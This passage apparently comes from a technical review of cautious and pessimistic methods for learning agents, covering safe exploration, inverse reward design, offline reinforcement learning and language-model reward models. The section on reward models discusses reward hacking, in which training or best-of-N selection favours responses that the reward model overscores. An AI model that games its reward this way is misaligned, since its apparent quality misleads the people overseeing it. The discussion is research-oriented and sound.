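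The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own method, which classifies a setting as safe in the same way as the row of cells, using limits on the slope and the measurement error. If both limits are correct, it never makes an unsafe test. The method still uses a statistical model to choose where to look next, but a bad model only wastes time. Janson and colleagues' robot planner also avoids relying on guesses for safety. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that their method explores everything it safely could, though it did well in their tests.

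Someone still has to supply the limits. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive the norm bound from what they usually know about a system. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that does so. The latter paper also argues that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating a slope limit because the measurements the agent would need must already be safe.

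Their objection seems right for the first few steps. An estimate also carries over to untested states only if they resemble the tested ones, so estimating the limit replaces the original assumption with one about how similar the states are. As Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge, no method can guarantee safety if the safety value can jump without warning.

Safe sets are less useful for agents that work with files and accounts, where similar-looking actions can have very different effects. Two points a metre apart on a hillside usually have similar slopes, but of two folders whose names differ by one character, one may hold temporary files and the other the only backup. Deleting the first safely is almost no evidence that the second is safe to delete.

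### When the designer forgot the hazard

The agent may also see exactly what is in front of it but not know how bad it is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through.

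Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. A candidate for her true reward is more plausible the higher it scores the behavior her function produced on the training maps. Those maps had no lava, so a reward that heavily penalizes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples many plausible rewards and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them.

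Suppose each step has a penalty of 1. The direct route takes three steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes seven. The robot considers three equally plausible values for a lava cell: −10, 0 and +10.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −13 | −3 | +7 | −3 | −13 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still crosses the lava if it compares average rewards, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. It takes the detour if it compares worst cases instead. Its uncertainty therefore makes it careful only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added this pessimistic comparison.

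In their simulations, this robot largely avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and received each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target and the planner never received the original numbers. A system that replaces "unknown" with its best guess can therefore prevent later components from responding cautiously.

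The same rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They suggest asking the designer, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a version that has the designer compare reward functions. This version selects the comparisons that would be most informative, and it substantially outperformed the original in test environments.

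Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline against which rewards are measured. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. In the simulations, the average on the training maps worked best as a baseline, perhaps because the new maps still offered routes much like the old ones. The method can protect the robot only if the rewards it considers include something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by colour alone and scored each colour channel separately, it might be unable to represent "avoid lava".

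### Caution without a list of hazards

Inverse reward design needs a model of how the designer chose the reward. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, asked whether an agent could work out for itself what the cautious action is, using only its training experience. They set four tasks in which that action becomes harder to identify:

- The agent sees a handwritten digit and gets 1 point for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always pays 0.25.
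- There is no help. Naming a higher digit pays more if it is right and loses more if it is wrong, so low digits are the cautious answers when the agent can't tell what it is looking at.
- Help is back, but it pays only when a signal shows that it is available, and otherwise it is the worst choice.
- The agent drives a car on a grid. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road. In the test, they also appear on the road.

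After training on digits, the agent had to respond to pictures of clothing and letters. No one had told it which actions were cautious or that it would see unfamiliar pictures.

The algorithm begins with 2,000 neural networks trained to predict rewards from the same data, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions are similar for digits but often differ for anything else. The agent repeatedly draws *N* of the networks and adjusts its behavior to raise its score under the *k* that give it the lowest score. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, it optimizes for the lowest of 20 predictions, and with *k* equal to *N*, it optimizes for the average.

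Suppose the agent sees a boot, and 19 of 20 networks predict a reward of 0.9 for answering "7" while the last predicts 0.1. All 20 predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that goes by the average prediction answers "7", because the average for that answer is 0.86. The cautious agent goes by the worst prediction, which is only 0.1 for "7", so it asks for help.

When shown one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for an agent that relied on a single network. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on only 2% of new digits. The letters it tried to answer were mostly those that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". In the third task, the cautious agents asked for help much more often on clothing when they could, and gave lower digits when they couldn't. In the fourth, they drove more slowly and hit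 fewer obstacles than the other agents, which nearly always drove at full speed.

These results are good evidence that a designer need not describe every hazard in advance. But when the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, preparing for the worst no longer made the agent ask for help. The networks had not seen enough data to learn that asking for help always gives the same reward, so the safe action looked as uncertain as the others and the agent had no reason to prefer it.

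The second weakness appeared when the agent had to choose its behavior for all the clothing pictures together. It asked for help on 29% of them, down from 89%. In this setting, the agent prepared for the networks whose predictions were worst on average over all the pictures, and a network that predicts a bad result for one boot may predict a good one for the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that their robot was more reliable when it assumed the worst separately at each step than when it did so once for the whole route.

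The driving result also doesn't show that the agent would suspect a new kind of hazard. It had already learned in training that hitting an obstacle in a ditch is bad, so it only had to apply that lesson in a new place. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what its actions will do and is unsure only about the rewards. The next section covers agents that learn from a fixed set of data, where a related approach lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly.

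### Making the mistakes somewhere else

An agent can also make its catastrophic mistakes in simulation, where they do no damage. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first train an agent in a range of simulations, then move it to a new setting where crashes matter. An ensemble of networks learns to predict what will happen and whether it will be catastrophic. In the new setting, the agent plans to avoid predicted catastrophes and keeps updating the networks.

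The agent practised driving round a corner in cars with widths between 0.05 and 0.1. When the car was 0.2 wide, only the version that penalised predicted catastrophes made the turn, by driving more slowly and swinging wide. Pessimism about the wrong quantity can be worse than no pessimism. A second version, which prepared for low rewards instead of catastrophes, scored about 750 on a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot. The first version scored about 1,400, and an agent with no special caution scored nearly 1,200.

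This method reduces failures but does not eliminate them. When the agent had to balance a pole much longer than any it had practised with, nearly every method failed in nearly every attempt, and caution only delayed the fall. People must also label the catastrophes in the simulations, so the method needs a list of hazards, unlike Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agents.

Sanchez and colleagues teach the agent about danger it never experiences by showing it a few short image sequences that lead to a fatal outcome. The agent stores these in memory and penalizes itself whenever its recent views resemble one. In a simulated street scene where a wrong move ends the trial without explanation, it learned to avoid the danger. When they changed the threshold for this "fear", the agent showed a range of behavior that they compare to anxiety disorders. In a robot, this would amount to over-caution.

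### Asking a mentor

If an agent can't safely try something, it can ask someone who knows. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* what such an agent could achieve with unlimited computing power. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. The user sets a level of pessimism, such as 95%. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst outcome across those models is best.

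Suppose it has four models and two plans, with values between 0 and 1:

| Model | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

At 80% pessimism, the agent considers the first two models and chooses plan A. At 95%, it also considers the third and chooses plan B. If it considered all four, both plans would have a worst case of 0, and it would have no basis for choosing. Every action would be a disaster in some conceivable world, so an agent that takes all those worlds seriously can't act. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

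A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if that estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its worst case is 0. With a worst case of 0.5, an estimate of 0.8 for the mentor and a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it lets the mentor choose 15% of the time. An unfamiliar situation makes the agent more likely to defer because it lowers the worst case, though the rule doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly.

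Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls toward zero. They also prove that for any event within a chosen limit of complexity, the user can set the pessimism high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. This holds even for events the designers didn't think to forbid. For example, if nobody has ever emptied the company's bank account, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't be the first to do so.

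The third guarantee is the closest thing in this literature to a conservative default against hazards that nobody has imagined, but it stops applying to an event once that event has happened, and the mentor may still cause it. The guarantee also applies to good events, as with the robot that avoids gold.

Cohen and Hutter's proofs require that the true world is on the agent's list of models, that the mentor's way of acting is on a second list, and that the mentor is available whenever the agent asks. The first list can include every world that a computer could simulate, but then no real computer could run the agent. A practical version would have to use a shorter list or an approximation, and the theorems don't cover an agent whose list leaves out the true world.

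Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches the agent and intervenes, because a person who would never cause a complicated failure by accident may still not recognise that an agent is heading toward one. The same concern applies to any system that relies on people to approve an agent's plans.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) takes up the same problem for agents that learn while they act. The agent can ask less often over time only if it can use an answer from one situation to learn about others. Otherwise, it would have to keep asking or keep taking risks. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this because each of its models covers every situation, so an observation in one situation can rule out a model for all of them.

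## Why does learning from a fixed dataset reward pessimism?

Most agents in the previous section could learn more as they went, by taking a measurement or asking someone. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must work out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying anything itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples of where this is useful. Nobody can simulate patients or students accurately, and a learner that experiments on them can do harm.

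### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An offline agent can't test an estimate before relying on it, so an option that looks good by luck keeps looking good. Suppose an agent can choose among 21 routes. Route A succeeded in 600 of 1,000 recorded trips. The other 20 routes have only four recorded trips each, and each has a true success rate of 50%. Any one of them has a 5 in 16 chance of succeeding in at least three of its four trips, which would make it look better than A. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is more than 99.9%. An agent that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose a worse route than A, even with more data about A.

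Each route's estimate is correct on average, but the chosen route's estimate tends to be too high because the agent chose the route with the highest estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the error. The problem gets worse when a policy involves many steps, because there are then far more policies than data. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, add that most policies are bad, so a policy that ranks first by luck is probably bad.

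A lower confidence bound corrects for this by subtracting a margin that shrinks as the evidence grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin, or half-width, as

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of samples and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 5%. Consider two options, one with a good average from many samples and one with a better average from very few:

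| Option | Average | Samples | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.90 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1 (the maximum) |

An agent that chooses by the average takes B, and so does an optimist that chooses by the upper bound. The pessimist chooses by the lower bound and takes A. If B's average stayed at 0.90, the pessimist would switch to B at 16 samples, so its conservative default gives way to evidence at a predictable point. With more options, the intervals must be wider, because each extra interval is another chance to be wrong.

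### Three sources of loss

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, show why the pessimist's choice is sensible by splitting its loss, or regret, into three terms. The loss is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the chosen one, and it equals the sum of

1. the true value of the best policy minus its estimate,
2. the estimate for the best policy minus the estimate for the chosen one, and
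3. the estimate for the chosen policy minus its true value.

The second term is never positive, because the agent chose the policy with the highest estimate. The third is how much the agent overestimated that policy. If every estimate is a valid lower bound, the third term can't be positive either, so the loss is at most the first term, which is how much the agent underestimates the best policy.

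The next table applies this to options A and B, with an assumed true value of 0.60 for A and two alternative true values for B.

| True value of B | Rule | Choice | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Highest average | B | 0 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | Highest lower bound | A | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Highest average | B | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Highest lower bound | A | 0.58 | −0.34 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

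When a dataset contains little data on option B, the shortage hurts a pessimistic learner only if B is better than option A.

Buckman and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require the best policy to be well covered. A pessimist's loss is small if the data are informative about at least one good policy. An agent that takes its estimates at face value needs informative data on every policy it might choose, because a single large overestimate can mislead it.

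Coverage theory reflects the same difference. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) list the assumptions researchers make about data coverage, from strong to weak. The strongest is that the data include every action in every reachable state. The weakest, which they consider arguably the minimum needed, is that the data include everything one optimal policy would do.

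### Pessimism over many steps

A plan with several steps needs a margin at each one. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step:

1. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
2. It subtracts a penalty large enough that, with high probability, it covers the error in every one of these estimates.
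3. If the result is below zero, the lowest possible value, it uses zero.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state and passes that value back to the step before.

In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the data. It works like an exploration bonus with the sign reversed.

Suppose the records for Map 1 come from robots that always took the detour. None of them enters the "?" cell, so that move gets the full penalty, which brings its value to zero. If there are enough records of the detour, its value stays above zero and the agent takes it. The penalty applies everywhere to some degree, and the conservative default for an unknown cell is the extreme case.

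Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If that path has three steps with penalties of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the loss is at most 0.20, however poorly the data cover the rest of the building. They also prove that, for a standard class of problems, no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

### Penalising actions that are absent from the data

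Large problems have too many states to count visits to each one. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) avoids counting by changing how a neural network learns the value of each action. Training normally fits these values to the recorded results. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a term that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. If the two sets of actions match, the effects cancel out.

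In the simplest case, where each action has a separate value, the result is

learned value = ordinary estimate − α × (policy's share ÷ data's share − 1)

where α is the weight of the penalty and each share is how often the policy or the data choose that action. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the policy would choose them 40% and 60% of the time. With α = 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.06 and that of B falls by 0.50. The policy's average value falls by 0.28. CQL therefore doesn't lower every value, and its basic guarantee is that the policy's average is no higher than the truth.

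If an action never appears in the data, no recorded result counteracts the penalty on its estimated value. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2020) explains that the penalty should therefore mostly affect unfamiliar actions with mistakenly high values, because recorded results keep the estimates for familiar actions from falling too far.

The drawback is that a rare action can still be well understood. If B makes up 1,000 of 100,000 records, a lower confidence bound penalises it very little, but CQL still penalises a policy that switches to it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a related problem on two simulated walking and running tasks, where CQL did worse as the share of random actions in the data increased. In a theoretical analysis, Buckman and colleagues found that methods that penalise any departure from the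 recorded behavior may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Extra random data should do little harm to a method that penalises uncertainty instead.

### Making the unknown a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to formally treating the unseen as hazardous. Its method first learns a model that predicts what each action will do, then labels every combination of state and action as known or unknown. The agent plans in an altered version of this model, where every unknown combination leads to an imaginary state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a large penalty at every step there.

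On Map 1, such an agent takes the detour. On Map 2, it stays where it is as long as waiting is better than HALT. Unlike a planner with a fixed conservative default, it would enter the unknown cell if every known option were worse.

In theory, an action is "known" if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be accurate enough, even if the action is absent from the data. The agent can therefore use unrecorded states if they are similar to recorded ones. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same data and call an action "unknown" if any two of them disagree by more than a set threshold. This label is reliable only if the networks disagree where their predictions are inaccurate, which depends on how they behave far from their data, as the next section discusses.

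With enough data, the remaining loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach something unknown. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step. The loss can be as large as 200 if the best policy starts with an unknown action, about 73 if it reaches one after 100 steps, and 1.3 after 500.

Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking, running and hopping robots. On a standard benchmark where 100 is expert performance, it averaged 64, compared with 55 for CQL. Planning with the learned model but without HALT worked about as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of the four robots, performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement as the policy increasingly exploited errors in the model. Pessimism prevented this collapse, but the method still needed good data. When the records came from random movements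 instead of a partly trained policy, the four-legged robot's score fell from 3,663 to 1,001.

Other methods use a graded penalty instead of a sharp line between known and unknown. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this is the main difference between MOReL and MOPO, a similar method from the same year. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a sharp line and sends the agent to a permanent end state, as MOReL does, but with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. A zero reward is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect to earn more than zero. In a task where each move has a penalty of 1, the unknown cell would become the most attractive place on the map, because entering it ends the penalties. As with the PDDL files, a small choice in the encoding can turn a conservative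 default into an optimistic one.

### When optimism does as well

Pessimism isn't always the best rule, even in theory. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared rules that choose the option with the highest lower bound, the highest average or the highest upper bound, and found that all three have nearly the same worst-case loss. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' result that pessimism is close to optimal. The other rules are close to optimal too, because the worst case depends on the least-sampled option and no rule can do much about that.

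Which rule does better depends on the problem. Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option, and optimism does well if they cover all the bad ones, since whatever remains must be good. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be close to the best on every problem.

With two options, one of them well sampled, pessimism and optimism are each better half the time. As the number of options grows, pessimism soon has the advantage more often. Suppose there are ten options and the data cover five of them, chosen at random. Optimism has the advantage only if those five are the five worst, which has a probability of 1 in 252. This calculation compares guarantees rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same trend.

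Real data don't cover options at random, however. Records from competent drivers or doctors probably include good choices, which strengthens the case for pessimism. But if everyone in the records followed the same bad policy, the best action may not appear.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies this second case. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two arms 100 times. The data show that the first arm pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty chooses the first arm every time and earns about 50. A neutral agent, which averages over what the second arm might pay, tries that arm for a while and then keeps whichever seems better. If it needs ten tries to find out, it earns about 90 when the second arm pays out 90% of the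 time and about 46 when the second arm pays out 10% of the time.

The neutral agent risks 4 to gain 40 only because a bad result is small and the agent can switch back. The calculation would be quite different if the second arm could end the trial, like the crater in the rover example.

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots. Across 33 datasets, their neutral method did roughly as well as the leading conservative ones, and it beat all previous results on seven. It did best when the data were low quality, or medium quality with moderate coverage. It still uses uncertainty, though not as a penalty. When the learned model's predictions become too uncertain, the method stops simulating further steps, so the agent doesn't learn from predictions that are probably wrong.

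### Setting the weight of the penalty

Someone has to decide how pessimistic the agent should be. With options A and B, the pessimist prefers A at the full margins but switches to B if the margins are scaled below about 47% of their full size. Buckman and colleagues' bound has a parameter that ranges from no pessimism to full pessimism. The best setting usually lies in between, but theory doesn't determine exactly where. Jin and colleagues' penalty includes a constant that their proof leaves unspecified, and Kidambi and colleagues tune their disagreement threshold.

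Tuning the weight by trying several values and seeing which policy does best requires acting in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The alternative is to estimate each policy's performance from the data. A simple method uses recorded runs that match what the new policy would do. If the recorded agent chose between two actions at random at each step, only about one run in a million would match a given plan for 20 steps. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

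Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks to estimate values. They average the two estimates and subtract half the difference between them, multiplied by a weight. They set the weight to 1 in every environment, which makes the result the lower of the two estimates, so 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.5. They use this lower estimate to steer training towards more reliable actions and report that it improved two existing methods. It isn't a confidence bound in Hoeffding's sense, because both networks can give the same wrong estimate.

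If the data don't cover any good policy, no weight will help. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends measuring coverage first and, if it is poor, waiting for more data before deploying the policy. In that case, the developer abstains rather than the agent.

### The same environment, or a changed one

All these guarantees assume that the data come from the environment where the agent will act. Jin and colleagues state this as their main assumption about the data. In this field, distribution shift usually means that the new policy visits different states from the old one while the environment stays the same.

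A lower confidence bound can be badly wrong if the environment has changed. Suppose option A is a corridor, and its 1,000 trips took place before builders blocked it. Its true value is now 0, but its lower bound is still 0.56. Another 9,000 old trips with the same average would raise the bound to 0.59. The margin measures how much luck could have affected the average, not whether the records are out of date.

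A different problem arises when the agent ends up in a state unlike any in its data. CQL lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, but only in familiar states. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adds a second penalty, for unfamiliar states. It identifies them by how much several models differ in their predictions of what actions do. Training lowers the values of these states and raises the values of those in the data. An agent pushed off its usual route should then head back towards familiar states, as well as avoid leaving them.

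Li, Tang and colleagues report that this improved on methods that consider only unfamiliar actions, but their theoretical guarantees are limited. They prove that the learned values never exceed the true ones if the new penalty is small enough relative to CQL's, and that unfamiliar states get lower values on average if the penalty is large enough. The first theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what every action does and what reward it brings. When the agent has to estimate these from data, the guarantee covers only states in the dataset. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the error in other states, because there are no observations of them.

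The method may therefore help after a small disturbance, when there are familiar states to return to. In an entirely new building, every state is unfamiliar, so favouring the least unfamiliar one may not help.

### Reward models that score too high

Developers of language models face the same selection problem. They often train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from. The harder the training pushes for high scores, the more it favours responses whose scores are too high.

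The pessimistic remedy is to train on a low estimate of the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) optimises the lowest score given by any reward model that fits the preference data reasonably well. It shows that adding a particular penalty during training has the same effect if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

The problem also occurs without further training, in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger.

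Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this effect with a second network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error is larger on unusual responses, and they subtract that error from the reward. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two other sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose from 512 responses by a small Llama model.

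| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% accuracy with fewer responses before its accuracy fell. A mixture of the reward model's score and the penalty worked best there, as Buckman and colleagues' theory suggests. In a separate test of the weights, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty made up 80% of the score, then slipped to 79.8% when the penalty was used alone.

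On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better. The system then picked the most typical-looking response, which can work only if the language model's typical responses are right often enough. The penalty still helped on questions unlike those it was trained on, probably because best-of-N sampling only has to compare responses to the same question. Even if all 512 responses looked unfamiliar, some looked more unfamiliar than others. A fixed threshold like MOReL's might have rejected them all.

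## What decides a neural network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

The methods in the previous section make an agent cautious by adding a penalty for thin evidence. A neural network without such a penalty still produces an output when its input is unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this output is often fairly predictable, because predictions tended to approach a single constant answer as inputs moved away from the training data. Many researchers had expected the output to be erratic and overconfident.

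### The best answer without looking

The constant is close to the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input and produce the same output every time. Kang, Setlur and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution:

f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct outputs for the N training examples, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With squared error, f* is the average of the correct outputs. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each label.

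If 10% of the cells in a network's training maps were hazardous, its constant solution is to predict a 10% chance of a hazard for every cell. This is a prior taken from the training data, not a pessimistic estimate. If hazards were rare enough in training, a planner that relied on this prediction would cross unknown cells.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one text dataset, then tested them on shifted versions, including corrupted photographs, sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by different customers. They used a separate classifier to measure how easily each test set could be told apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions generally came to the constant solution. Some networks also predicted their own margin of error. That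 margin grew in an illustrative test with rotated digits and noisy photographs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking toward zero.

The text result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway.

### Why predictions revert, and when they don't

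Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and usually adds a learned constant, called a bias. The weights respond most strongly to patterns that mattered in training. An unfamiliar input tends to match fewer of these patterns, so its signal weakens in the later layers and the biases largely determine the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues calculated what the networks would output with no signal at a late layer, and found it was close to the constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored.

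They also proved parts of this account for simplified networks. In these networks, the bias matches the constant solution if the training examples nearest the decision boundary have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports the claim that the signal weakens, finding that unfamiliar images produce smaller internal features. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a single constant prediction for inputs far from the data in models that work on tables, but only under an idealized assumption.

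The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved its predictions away from the constant solution. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when faces were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang, Setlur and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a pattern that resembles one the network learned in training.

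Networks that predict an unbounded number can also fail by extrapolating in a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that common networks fit a curve with straight pieces and extend the outermost piece indefinitely. A network that learned x² for values between −1 and 4 might predict about 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100 and the constant solution is about 4. The network probably doesn't fall back to the constant solution because a larger number produces a stronger version of the same signal, whereas a sketch lacks many of the patterns in a photograph.

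### When guessing is the default

Whether the constant solution is cautious depends on what the network learns to predict. Kang, Setlur and colleagues showed this with image classifiers that scored 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network predicted the score of every option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class scores −3.5 on average, while abstaining scores 0, so the network's constant solution was to abstain.

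The other network was a standard classifier, trained only to predict the correct class. Abstaining was never the correct class, so its constant solution never led it to abstain. Both networks scored about the same on familiar images. On unfamiliar ones, the first abstained more often and did increasingly better than the second, on all four datasets tested. The researchers expect specialised methods to do better still, but their approach needs no separate novelty detector.

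The same calculation applies to a question with four equally likely answers. If a wrong answer loses 4, a blind guess averages

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 4 = −2.75

and the default should be to abstain. If a wrong answer loses only 0.2, the average is 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10, and guessing becomes the default. The break-even penalty is one third.

A severe penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee caution if one answer is usually right. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the training questions, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 4. Always answering "yes" then averages 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. An agent whose training included almost no files that it should have kept could similarly learn to delete by default.

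### Language models and the questions they can't answer

A language model first learns from a huge body of text (pretraining), then from a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model's default comes mainly from the fine-tuning examples that the pretrained model lacks the knowledge to answer. The model struggles to learn the individual answers to these examples, so it learns the best blind guess for them as a group. The formula is the same as before, but the sum includes only the unfamiliar examples.

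The experiments tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. A trivia question's unfamiliarity was measured by how many wrong answers the pretrained model gave in 12 attempts. The experiments then changed how training treated the unfamiliar examples.

| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Tendency on unfamiliar test questions |
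|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MMLU | Correct answers spread evenly over A to D | Even spread over A to D |
| Supervised, MMLU | Correct answers half B and half C | B or C |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | Labelled with the true answer | Wrong answers |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | Labelled "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Reinforcement learning, both | Correct +2, wrong −3, abstaining −3 | Guessing |
| Reinforcement learning, both | Correct +2, wrong −3, abstaining 0 | Abstaining |

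Another TriviaQA model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to which questions were unfamiliar. It used the phrase about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The behaviour therefore depended on which examples had the label, not how many.

The reinforcement learning results match the payoff calculation. On a four-option question, a blind guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

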